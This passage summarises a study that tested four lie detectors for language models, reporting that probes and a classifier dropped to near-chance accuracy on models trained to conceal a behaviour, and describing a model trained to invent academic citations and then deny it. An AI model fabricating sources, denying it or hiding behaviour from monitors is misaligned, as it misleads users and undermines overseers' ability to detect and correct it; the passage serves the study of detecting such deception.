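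Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors: two probes, a classifier that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers to follow-up questions, and a language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers identified as honest. Guessing gives 0.5. When a prompt told models to lie, the probes and the classifier had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On 13 models trained to conceal a behaviour, their scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The language model that reads the reasoning scored 0.82 on these models, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

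One type of model in the study was trained to invent academic citations when answering questions about AI safety, and to deny it when asked. It openly mentioned the fabrication in its reasoning. The study tested whether detectors could recognize the denials as lies, but not whether they could recognize the citations as false. Ordinary invented citations need not involve an intention to deceive, so a detector that caught these denials might still miss them.
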